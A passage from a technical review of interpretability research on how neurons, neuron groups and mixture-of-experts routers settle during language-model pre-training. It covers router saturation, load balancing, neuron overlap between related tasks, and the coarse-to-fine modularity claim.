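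The neurons in both models ended up closer to their starting ranking than the multiplication predicts, so some of their changes must have reversed. The averaging argument implies such reversals, but it can't be the whole explanation, since neurons that only fluctuated around fixed roles would correlate as well over the whole run as between neighboring checkpoints. The experts in OLMoE ended up further from their starting ranking than predicted, which suggests that their small changes tended to go in the same direction.

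Zhou and colleagues measure the size of contributions, while Zhang and colleagues measure how well neurons predict labels, so the two studies could both be right about their own measures. The newer study still shows why a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring checkpoints is a poor definition of "settled". Most comparisons of OLMoE neurons between neighboring checkpoints exceeded 0.9, but the ranking was largely different by the end of training.

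### Specialization that stays while neurons change

Zhou and colleagues also distinguished how specialized a network is from which neurons are specialized. For each domain and layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each of two separate samples of text from that domain, then measured how many neurons the two sets shared. They also compared sets from different domains.

At OLMoE's earliest checkpoint, after 20 billion of about 5 trillion tokens, sets from the same domain shared 71% of their neurons and sets from different domains shared 21%. This 50-point gap hardly changed during the rest of pre-training, though the neurons in the sets did. Functional specialization was therefore present within the first half percent of training, which is consistent with the coarse-to-fine claim. But it was present in sets of single neurons, and under that claim, specialization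 at this scale should come later. These checkpoints can't show whether broader groups formed first, because both the groups and the sets had formed by the first checkpoint.

The division among experts sometimes sharpens late in training. Some experts have an unusually large share of neurons that are important for only one domain. In OpenMoE, such experts contained 49% of all these neurons at 200 billion tokens and 63% at 1.1 trillion. In OLMoE, the percentage stayed roughly level.

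Other studies disagree about whether single neurons settle at all, partly because they track different neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting weights. More of these neurons persisted between steps 200,000 and 300,000 than between steps 100,000 and 200,000, which suggests they were settling. But neurons that recur across models may be unusually stable, so the typical neuron may behave differently.

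The most careful study of single neurons, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), found no settling. It followed 169 pieces of Python, such as the keyword "for", through the pre-training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each piece, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons whose response to it as code most exceeded their response to the same word in a comment or string. Two separately drawn sets of test prompts picked out groups of neurons that overlapped by 84%, so Wilam counted only changes larger than 16% as real.

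For all 169 pieces, the set of neurons was still changing after 2 trillion tokens. The change beyond noise, measured over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, fell from 40% of the set to 30%. The model's predictions at positions where grammar forces the next token had stopped improving within the first 4% of training. Wilam could check those predictions for only 16 of the 169 pieces, but in those 16 the neurons kept changing long after the predictions stopped improving, and may never stop. A date such as 75% of training may therefore mark when gradually slowing change crosses a chosen threshold, not when a process ends.

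Wilam did not group the neurons, so the results don't allow a comparison of the two scales, but they still bear on the coarse-to-fine claim. Neurons that left a set returned later 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set. Each piece of grammar therefore seems to have a lasting pool of suitable neurons, with a changing selection of them handling it at any moment. This resembles what the 2023 study describes, except that here the individual neurons never settle.

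The sets of neurons also became more distinct. The overlap between the sets for two pieces of grammar fell by more than the noise for 11,402 of 14,196 pairs and rose for 1,868. One would expect this kind of late refinement if broad roles were splitting into narrower ones. It could also happen without any broad groups, if neurons started with mixtures of unrelated functions and gradually dropped some.

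### How the learning rate and the ruler affect the dates

Training runs often lower the learning rate toward the end. This makes all weights change more slowly, so correlations between neighboring checkpoints rise even if the network is still learning. Zhang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0001 and mention no schedule for lowering it, so it is unclear whether decay contributed to how late single neurons appeared to settle.

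Wilam could compare constant and falling learning rates, because most of the run had a constant rate and a short branch late in training had a falling one. On that branch, change slowed for all 169 pieces of Python. The training data changed at the same moment, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. Change also slowed while the rate was constant, so neurons can look more settled without learning-rate decay.

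Checkpoint spacing also affects when neurons seem to settle. Neurons have less time to change between closely spaced checkpoints, so saving every 1,000 steps instead of every 5,000 would probably have made both of the 2023 dates earlier. A similar effect briefly misled Wilam. The run's final checkpoints were closer together than earlier ones, so 12 pieces of Python seemed to settle at 1.5 trillion tokens until the rule took spacing into account.

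Wilam added artificial settling to the measured curves to test whether a better rule would detect real settling. The rule detected sudden settling in 99% of cases at every point in training tested, and gradual settling almost always if it came before about 500 billion tokens. It missed gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. The failure to find settling in the measured curves is therefore evidence against sudden settling, and against gradual settling in the first quarter of the run, but gradual settling near the end could have gone undetected.

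### How the claim has been used

Despite these problems, later papers often treat early modularity as established. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) credits Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) with finding that networks learn coarse partitions first and then refine them. It also takes this early emergence as a sign that modularity is a natural way to organize complex tasks, but early structure could just as well reflect common patterns in the data or simple functions.

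In the best-known follow-up, *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) clustered neurons in trained models by their incoming weights, usually into 64 groups, or experts, in one or two layers. During fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), they allowed only the 16 or 32 best-matching experts to act on each input. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average scores on eight language tasks rose by 0.7 points for BERT-Large and 0.8 for GPT2-XL. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama-30B improved from 56.2% to 57.1%.

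Some experts in BERT-Large were clearly selective. One was active on two of the eight tasks and almost inactive on two others, while another was active on all eight. But Qiu and colleagues found that the groups helped only during fine-tuning. The model kept its improvement when they merged the experts back into an ordinary layer afterwards, but fine-tuning an ordinary model and then splitting it into experts brought no improvement on average. They suggest that the experts left out during fine-tuning contained neurons that would have interfered with learning the task.

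These results make it more likely that the clusters are meaningful, since the clusters are useful for something other than the measure that identified them. The results don't show when the clusters formed, because the experiments started from finished models. The researchers rely on the earlier work for evidence that clusters emerge early. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) also studied finished models. It found that the neurons most specialized for each of seven abilities were largely different, and it left sorting neurons into groups to future research. None of these papers repeats the comparison of experts and neurons with the averaging effect removed.

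### A fairer test of the order

Improving the original experiment would take fairly little computing. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their network in about three days on eight graphics processors, and most of the changes concern what to save and how to score it. The network should train at a constant learning rate, with a second run on the same data at a falling rate to show how lowering the rate affects the results. Researchers should also score the network before its first training step, because some structure may not come from training. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) reports that related tasks already rely on overlapping neurons at step zero.

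To put neurons and experts on an equal footing, one can average each neuron's score over several checkpoints saved close together. If r is the correlation between two single readings, the average of n readings has a reliability of

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average and a second average made in the same way. For r = 0.5 and n = 20 it is 0.95, the same as for the experts in the example above. So twenty extra checkpoints around each point of interest would offset the advantage experts get from averaging over 192 neurons. The checkpoints must be close enough together that little learning happens between them, but far enough apart that their fluctuations are independent. A short pilot run could find a suitable spacing.

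It would also help to split each neuron's score into the mean of its expert and the neuron's deviation from that mean. An ordinary neuron score contains both, so it can look settled only because the expert's mean has settled. The deviations isolate the fine detail that networks are supposed to learn late.

Each part should then be compared with its value at the end of training, not at the next checkpoint. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities can correct for any remaining unreliability. If the deviations at 15% of training correlate at 0.60 with the final ones, and their reliability is 0.5 at 15% and 0.9 at the end, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.45, or 0.89. The arrangement at 15% would then be nearly the final one, although noise made it look only partly formed.

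The possible explanations predict different results for the corrected correlations.

| Course of training | Expert means, 15% against the end | Neurons' deviations, 15% against the end |
|---|---|---|
| Groups settle first, neurons later | High | Low |
| Both settle early, neurons fluctuate | High | High |
| Both keep changing | Low | Low |

For T5, researchers would have to run this comparison with both the groups found at 15% of training and the final groups. If the early groups predicted later scores well but the final groups did not fit the early scores, the network would have replaced one partition with another.

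Even clear evidence for the first row would show only that large units settle before small ones. To learn whether broad functions come before narrow ones, researchers would need questions at both levels, such as whether a text is about medicine and which of two diseases it describes. They could then take the checkpoint at 15% of training and disable the groups found in it. If the groups are early modules for broad functions, disabling the medical one should worsen predictions about all diseases but barely affect predictions on legal text and computer code.

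## When mixture-of-experts routers fix their assignments

A mixture-of-experts model has its groups from the start, so researchers can directly measure when the division of tokens among the experts stops changing. In the fastest-settling layers of several language models, roughly 60% of the final assignments are in place within the first few percent of training. This supports the claim that a division of work forms early, although much of that division seems to follow kinds of words rather than broad topics. It can't support the claim that fine detail comes later, because the assignments don't show when individual neurons inside an expert settle.

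### Agreement with the final router

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, introduced a measure called router saturation. They run the same text through an earlier checkpoint and the final one, then count how many of each token's experts are the same:

saturation at step t = average over tokens of (number of experts chosen both at step t and at the end / k)

Here k is the number of experts that process each token, and E is the number of experts in each layer. In OLMoE, k = 8 and E = 64. If five of a token's eight experts at step t are also among its final eight, the token scores 5/8, or 62.5%. If experts were picked at random, the average score would be k/E, or 12.5% for OLMoE.

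Saturation was up to about 60% after 5,000 training steps and up to about 80% at 40% of training. On a scale where chance is 0 and full agreement is 1, these values become (0.60 − 0.125)/0.875 = 0.54 and 0.77. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the first checkpoint as 1% of pre-training, but the model had trained on 20 billion of 5.1 trillion tokens by then, or about 0.4%.

Because saturation compares each checkpoint with the end of training, it captures the combined effect of small changes that researchers can miss when they compare only neighboring checkpoints. But its chance level assumes that all experts are equally popular. If half of OLMoE's experts were four times as popular as the other half, two unrelated routers would agree on 17% of choices instead of 12.5%. A router that sent every token to the same eight experts from the start would have a saturation of 100%, even though it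 never learned to send different tokens to different experts.

Saturation can also underestimate how settled the routing is. A token's eighth- and ninth-ranked experts may have almost equal scores, so a tiny change in the weights can swap them even though the division of work is essentially the same.

An expert's role can still change after its assignment settles. Zhou and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts kept many of their tokens after the first checkpoint, but their contributions to the output changed a good deal.

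### Short runs and long runs

Two later studies applied the measure to much shorter training runs. In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained seven open models, the largest with 10.3 billion parameters. Each layer has 64 experts, and eight process each token, including two shared experts that process every token regardless of the router. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) compared several kinds of router in models with 66 experts and 158 million or 679 million parameters.

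| Model | Tokens in whole run | Point in training | Saturation | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | 0.4% | Up to 60% | 0.54 |
| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | 40% | Up to 80% | 0.77 |
| *On DeepSeekMoE* | 6.5 or 26 billion | 5% | Up to 60% | About 0.55 |
| FLAME-MoE, largest | 23 billion | 50% | Over 70% in most layers | 0.56 to 0.66 |

The last figure is a range because the score depends on whether it includes the shared experts. They always match, so including them raises the chance level from about 13% to 32%.

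These percentages of training aren't directly comparable, because the runs differ in length. FLAME-MoE's entire run used about as many tokens as OLMoE had seen at its first checkpoint. Saturation always reaches 100% at the last checkpoint, wherever training stops, so a shorter run makes the router look more settled at a given token count. If OLMoE's training had ended at 40 billion tokens, its router at 20 billion would probably have matched the final one much more closely. Kang and colleagues also report that saturation rose sharply "within the first few thousand steps", but their run had only 11,029 steps, so 3,000 steps would be more than a quarter of it.

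The slowdown in routing changes is clearer than the point at which assignments become fixed. OLMoE's fastest layers went from chance to 0.54 in 20 billion tokens, then took about 2 trillion more to gain another 0.23.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, call this slowdown "router ossification". In small models with 64 experts, they recorded each token's top expert every 200 steps. Agreement between neighboring checkpoints was close to chance from the start to step 200, 60% from step 200 to step 400 (10% of the way through training), and above 95% by the end. Changes could still add up over many checkpoints.

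Jha and colleagues also varied how often the models saw the same text, keeping the total amount of training fixed. From step 600 onward, routing was generally more stable in models that saw the same text more often, though this trend did not hold at 32 passes in the smallest models. We would expect this if new text is part of the reason tokens move between experts.

### Deeper layers first

In OLMoE, routing settles sooner in the later layers, and the first layer takes much longer to settle than the rest. FLAME-MoE shows a similar trend, although its first layer has no experts. In AlexNet, by contrast, neurons' responses to classes settled first in the early layers.

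The order in the language models is surprising, because a deep layer's input has passed through all the layers below it, which are still changing. Possibly, different layers route by different information. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the token it has just read. If the model learns many of its common predictions early, deep routers would have a stable signal to route by. None of these studies tests that explanation.

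The two studies found different patterns for a token's top expert. In OLMoE, the top expert settled more slowly than the full set of eight, as if the router first narrowed the choice to eight experts and then chose the top one, which would be a small coarse-to-fine process. But in FLAME-MoE, agreement was higher for the top expert than for larger sets, so the pattern doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models in general.

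### Words or topics

An expert could specialize in a topic, such as medicine, or in a kind of word, such as family terms. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for both in the fully trained OLMoE. For words, they measured how often each expert was the router's top choice for a given token. In one middle layer, a single expert was the top choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother" and for most occurrences of "daughter" and "father". Other experts handled religious words, place names or connectives such as "therefore". The OpenMoE paper had likewise concluded that routing in its model depended mainly on the token itself and hardly at all on context.

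OLMoE's experts also differ by topic. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from scientific papers, while general web text was spread fairly evenly across experts. But topics have their own vocabularies, so an expert that seems to specialize in a topic may specialize in certain words instead. For example, one expert that processed many tokens from both scientific papers and computer code favored units of measurement, such as "GHz". Researchers could test the two explanations by tracking one word across settings, such as "cell" in biology papers and in prison novels. An expert that specializes in biology should process "cell" only in the papers, while one that specializes in the word should process it in both.

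*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyzes a simplified model in which each input carries one signal for its cluster and another for its label. It proves that the router learns to use the cluster signal and not the label signal. A cluster in real text could be either a topic or a group of similar words, so the proof doesn't show which of these a router would use.

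A division by words is coarse in the size of its units, like the grouping in the 2023 study, and it is a functional partition if the experts process their tokens differently. But it needn't involve broad distinctions. A router in an early layer can identify a word almost directly from the token's vector, without representing the meaning of the passage. We would therefore expect a division by words early in training if networks learn simple things first, whether or not they learn broad things first.

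Part of such a division may arise without a trained router. Occurrences of the same word have similar vectors in the first layers, so even a random router tends to send them to the same experts. A router frozen at its random starting weights is therefore a useful null model for specialization.

It is also unclear what the early assignments in OLMoE were based on, because the analysis of words and topics used only the final checkpoint. For several experts in FLAME-MoE's last layer, Kang and colleagues picked the two tokens most strongly tied to each expert at the end of training and measured those ties at earlier checkpoints. The ties grew stronger throughout training, which suggests that specialization kept developing after much of the routing had settled. But some of that growth comes from how the tokens were selected. Tokens picked for their strong ties at the end will tend to have weaker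 ties at other times, even if the ties only fluctuate without any trend. It would be fairer to pick the tokens halfway through training and trace them in both directions.

A separate measurement from the same layer avoids much of this problem. Among pairs of experts that often processed the same token, the highest rate of joint use kept rising after the first 10% of training, from 0.51 to 0.70 by the end. The highest pair was picked anew at each checkpoint, so the rise doesn't depend on choosing a pair at the end.

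### What load balancing imposes

Left to themselves, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any correction for this, the first layer initially sent every token to one expert. A second expert later received some tokens, while the others remained almost unused. Most training runs therefore add a penalty for uneven use:

balancing loss = E × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × average probability the router gives it)

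With one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if all experts are used equally and 64 if one of 64 experts receives every token with certainty. The penalty improved OLMoE's performance, but the network did not divide tokens among many experts unprompted, because the penalty requires them to be spread out. Training still determines which tokens go together.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) show in *MoE Routing Testbed* that the penalty can also affect which tokens share an expert. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts, four of which processed each token. They measured each expert's purity, the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, and averaged it over experts. They left out tokens that appear in every language, such as digits and punctuation.

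When the researchers balanced expert use within each sequence, the models could have high purity or a balanced load across experts, but not both. A sequence in Thai had to spread its tokens over all the experts, including any that might otherwise have specialized in German. When balancing covered all 64 sequences in a batch, different languages could use different experts while the overall load stayed even. The method of balancing mattered much less than the amount of text it covered.

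Differences in the balancing rule may help explain why some models seem to divide tokens by word and others by topic. If every passage must use all experts equally, the router can't send most of a passage's tokens to a few experts on its topic. It has to divide the tokens by something that varies within the passage, such as the kind of word.

Routing patterns can persist after the load-balancing penalty is removed. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE without the penalty, and the model used its experts about as evenly as before. Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training, though, so this doesn't show that the patterns would last indefinitely.

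### Routing that sharpens slowly or changes again

In the eight-language experiment, purity and evenness of use took 25% to 30% of training, or about 3 billion tokens, to level off. These measures can level off while individual tokens still change experts, so the assignments may have fully stabilized later.

*ERMoE* (2025) describes a model that sorts images of brain tissue, whose routing appears to settle more slowly. After one pass through the training images, its router gave most experts low scores and spread the images widely among them. After 300 passes, one expert handled images of cerebrospinal fluid with a score of 0.91. The scores measure how well an image matches patterns built into each expert's weights, so routing can't become strong until the experts specialize. But the comparison covers only the first and last passes, so the routing could have sharpened early or late in training.

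A small bilingual model provides better evidence that an early division can change. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained it on English for eight epochs and then gradually added German. They sorted test words into irregular forms, words that follow grammatical rules, and words that link clauses. They then used mutual information, which is zero when two things are unrelated, to measure how strongly a word's category was related to the experts the router favored.

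The connection formed quickly in the early epochs, weakened in every layer after epoch 8, and then leveled off. The German text added in epoch 9 probably caused the weakening, although without that context it would look like an early partition partly dissolving. Routing that looks fixed may be stable only as long as the mixture of training text stays the same.

At the end of training, the connection was strongest in the third of the four layers with experts, at 0.115. A perfect connection would have scored at least 1.1, so the experts were far from dividing the categories cleanly. With the router frozen at its random starting weights, the score was still 0.027, about a quarter of the trained model's, so some of the apparent specialization didn't require the router to learn. The other layers were still training, which could have made the vectors reaching the frozen router easier to separate.

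The random seed also affected which language's words the experts divided most clearly. When Gopinath and colleagues mixed the languages from the start, the connection was much stronger for English in one run (0.65 against 0.11) and stronger for German in another run with a different seed (0.21 against 0.08).

### Whether early fixing does harm

Some designs fix the routing deliberately. Hash Layers (2021) assigned tokens to experts by a fixed formula based on their IDs, and this worked about as well as the learned routers of the time, or better. StableMoE (2022) trained the router first and then froze it, which reportedly gave better results than routers that kept changing. DeepSeek-V4 still uses a fixed formula in its first layers. A model can evidently learn well even if some of its assignments never change.

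In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixing assignments early is harmful. They say routers settle on assignments before the experts have matured, while load balancing limits how often any expert can be used. Some experts later become very good at a particular kind of task, but the router doesn't use them more.

To test whether better choices were available, the researchers forced trained models to use certain experts. Adding three experts to every token's usual set raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a commonsense test from 71.7% to 74.4%. The researchers found these experts by trying the three most-used ones in each layer on the same test, so part of the gain may be luck. On a mathematics competition, their full method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 80.7% to 84.7%, or about one more problem in 30.

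These gains suggest that the final routing could have been better for those tasks, but they are not evidence that early fixing was the reason. Chen and colleagues did not follow any routers through training, and relied on earlier work for when routing becomes fixed. A router that settled late could also make poor choices, especially if load balancing continued to the end of training. The routers' preferences were also mostly sound, since the most successful changes were modest. Adding an expert worked best when it was already among the router's top 16 choices, and forcing it into the eight experts used for every token lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics tests.

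Jha and colleagues suspected that fixed routing causes a different kind of harm when training data repeat, because each expert is trained on the same small share of the text again and again. Their mixture-of-experts models did begin to get worse after about four passes through the same text, compared with eight for ordinary models. But adding noise to the router's input made no clear difference to performance. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, greatly reduced the damage, and the researchers concluded that it did not do so by making the routing less fixed. They now think the main problem is what the experts learn.

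Their experiments also show that fixed routing doesn't guarantee specialization, since two experts can receive different tokens and still learn similar functions. To check for this, the researchers removed one expert at a time from finished models and measured how much the loss rose. In models with 128 experts, the typical increase was 2.3 times as large after 32 passes through the same text as after a single pass through new text. With 16 experts, it was only 1.1 times as large. Routing settled early in all of these models, but how much an individual expert mattered varied a lot between them.

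Freezing the routers of otherwise identical models at 1%, 10% and 40% of training would test more directly whether fixing assignments early is harmful. If it is, the model whose router was frozen earliest should end with the highest loss. The reverse order, in which experts develop before the router settles, is also possible in theory. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025), the experts first explore the data, and the router then learns to send each cluster to the experts that suit it. But the proof applies to a procedure that trains the experts and router in separate stages, so it shows that this order can work without showing that ordinary training follows it.

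Falke and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of when tokens are assigned to experts from the effect of how well they are assigned. They built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language before training began. Assigning every token by language gave the worst results, because digits, punctuation and many names belong to no single language. The best version assigned only the half of the tokens whose language was easiest to recognize and let the router learn the rest. It reached a lower loss than any fully learned router, even though half of its tokens were restricted to their language's four experts from the first step.

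## Neurons shared by related tasks in finished models and in the first training steps

In finished language models, related tasks share many neurons, while unrelated tasks use mostly different ones. One study from 2026 finds this pattern in six large models, and another finds a faint version of it in a network with random weights. The overlap before training probably comes from the test sentences, rather than from a broad partition that training only sharpens. Finished models also can't show the order in which their structure developed.

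### Scoring neurons on a minimal pair

Both studies use attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer. It needs a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. After "The keys on the table" the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and calculates a score for each neuron:

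score = (activity on original prompt − activity on alternative prompt) × gradient of the answer difference

The answer difference is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". The gradient is the rate at which this difference changes as the neuron's activity rises. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and each extra unit of activity raises the answer difference by 0.2. The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same on both prompts or if its activity has no effect on the verb.

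The score approximates the effect of replacing a neuron's activity on the original prompt with its activity on the alternative. Testing each neuron separately would take about 1.8 million runs per prompt in a model with 32 billion parameters, while the approximation takes two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to its change in activity, so it misjudges neurons whose effect levels off. Both studies also score neurons only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron's response to the plural at the word "keys" does not count toward its score.

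The researcher adds up the scores over many pairs and keeps the highest-scoring neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks can then be measured with the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in at least one set

If two sets of 1,000 neurons have 229 in common, the overlap is 229/1,771, or 12.9%.

### Four kinds of task in six finished models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this method to 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects, doing arithmetic, predicting whether an object floats, and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

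The domains come from research on the human brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that the brain's language areas respond when people read sentences but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs. Some people who have lost almost all language to a stroke can still play chess. The review suggests that a model would need separate mechanisms for language and thought in order to use language as people do.

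Han and colleagues tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers ablated one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task. They replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the other task's alternative prompt, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks shared a domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

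| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

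The averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain ablations. If the four domains counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation result could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

The pattern held in every model. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps also sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. But Han and colleagues set the algorithm to return four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups.

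### How close the groups come to being modules

The separation is clearest among the neurons with the highest scores. When Han and colleagues widened each set from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In one 32-billion-parameter model, ablating these wider sets lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The models therefore have small sets of specialized neurons among many that serve several domains. The study doesn't divide whole layers into groups.

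Even the narrow sets overlap across domains by 3.0%, roughly 60 times the overlap of about 0.05% expected by chance between two sets each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons. Some of the shared neurons may have a general function, such as preparing an answer in the requested format.

The damage depends on the type of ablation. In the 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues also replaced each neuron's activity with its average, which removes its information without adding anything misleading. The loss within domains fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Other domains lost even less, so the neurons are selective. But the model could do most of its physical reasoning without their information, which suggests that many other neurons contribute or can compensate.

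Different neurons can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers extracted circuits (sets of connected components) from models doing the same task on different kinds of input. The circuits differed in structure, although the task involved only one mechanism. To check that their method could detect real specialization, the researchers also trained small models that could reach an answer either by retrieving it from the prompt or by using a memorized rule. Components specific to one route did not help with the other. The ablations by Han and colleagues provide similar functional evidence, which makes their case stronger than overlap alone would.

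Other studies of language models find less separation. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes language-selective units found in 18 models. Ablating these units damages language far more than ablating random ones. But mechanisms for grammar and word form are only partly separate from those for reasoning and knowledge, and don't form a single language network.

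In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked skills to parts of three Llama-family models by pruning the models and measuring their performance on multiple-choice datasets. When they clustered the skills by the parts involved, the clusters didn't match categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Fine-tuning the parts most relevant to a set of skills didn't clearly improve accuracy more than fine-tuning randomly chosen parts of the same total size.

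The two results can both be right. Bhandari and colleagues studied components much larger than single neurons, and Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains side by side in the same layers. A large component would therefore contain neurons for several domains, and clustering large components could easily miss the separation between those neurons.

### Shared words and shared templates

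Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings, so tasks in a domain might share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. Han and colleagues tested this by measuring prompt similarity in four ways and clustering the tasks by each measure.

| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
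|---|---|
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Average word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| One model's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

None of the four text measures reproduced the domains nearly as well as the neurons did. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This excess was 0.38 standard deviations after controlling for shared vocabulary but only 0.14 after controlling for sentence embeddings, so the meaning of the prompts probably explains part of the overlap. The models also used many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words, although "132 − 129" shares no words with "one hundred and thirty-two minus one hundred and twenty-nine".

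These controls account less well for prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case and a one-word answer, so some of their overlap could come from neurons that copy the format of the examples. Han and colleagues could check this with data they already have, because three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. If format matters, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do.

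### Why weaker models are not earlier stages

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed most of the reasoning tasks, often giving the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its neurons showed a division between language and the other domains, but no clear separation of formal, physical and social reasoning. When the language tasks were left out of the comparison, the difference between overlap within and across domains almost disappeared.

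The weak model has a broad division and the strong ones have finer divisions. This is consistent with the coarse-to-fine claim but doesn't test it directly, because GPT-2 had finished training and its structure isn't an early stage of a larger model's. The larger models also had more and newer training data, and further training to follow instructions, and any of these differences could have contributed to their finer divisions.

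It is also doubtful that "the rest" is a coarse group in GPT-2. If formal, physical and social reasoning began as one module, their tasks should share many neurons with each other and few with language. Han and colleagues don't report such a group. GPT-2 could instead have a set of neurons for language and no organized group for tasks it can't do. Such a model would acquire its groups one at a time as it learned each domain, without splitting a broad group into finer ones.

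The measure may also make a failing model look unstructured. Attribution patching is used to find the neurons that make a model favor one answer over the other. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, there is little difference to measure, and the top-scoring neurons will be partly arbitrary.

GPT-2 has finer specialization on other tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on 12 tasks, including some that require choosing a larger number. Some units mattered for most tasks, some for one family of related tasks, and some for a single task. The specialized units were concentrated in the attention parts of the later layers, which Han and colleagues did not examine. GPT-2's apparent coarseness therefore depends on which tasks and units researchers choose.

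*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes three signs that together make a structure a strong candidate for a specialized mechanism: sudden changes during training, trends across model sizes, and solutions that fall into distinct clusters across random seeds. The comparison with GPT-2 addresses only model size. *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (2025) tracks a model across checkpoints and finds that internal specialization for syntax rises with accuracy on grammar. This result covers change over time but only one domain, so it can't show whether a broad division between domains came before finer ones.

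### Overlap before the first training step

For *Pre-carved Niches*, Guangqi Li and Yongxin Li trained Pythia-410M from random weights twice, applying attribution patching at every step. They followed the longer run for 165 steps, about the first thousandth of Pythia's usual 143,000. Those 165 steps cover about 350 million tokens, while OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after 20 billion.

The 14 tasks cover language, physical reasoning and social reasoning, but not formal reasoning. For each task, Li and Li took the top 1% of neurons, or 983, and defined overlap as the percentage of these that two tasks share. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those for the large models.

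The main result comes from two grammar tasks in which a noun has to agree with the word before it. One uses regular nouns, such as "this boy" and "these boys", and the other uses irregular ones, such as "that axis" and "those axes". Before any training, the tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. Li and Li conclude that a rough version of the final partition exists before learning, and they call it "pre-carved".

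They compare the 15.3% with a baseline of 4.2%, which is the average overlap, after one training step, between these two tasks and a third grammar task that puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish". This is a strange baseline because the tasks are so closely related. It also changes with training, since the same pairs shared only 2.8% to 2.9% before the first step. The average overlap of unrelated tasks, measured before training, would be easier to interpret.

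Li and Li leave the cause of the early overlap open, but the test sentences suggest one. The researchers score neurons at the last token before the answer. In the regular and irregular tasks, that token is the word that changes, such as "this" or "these". Even a network with random weights responds differently to different words. A neuron that happens to respond very differently to "this" and "these" therefore tends to score higher in both tasks, even before the network has learned anything about nouns.

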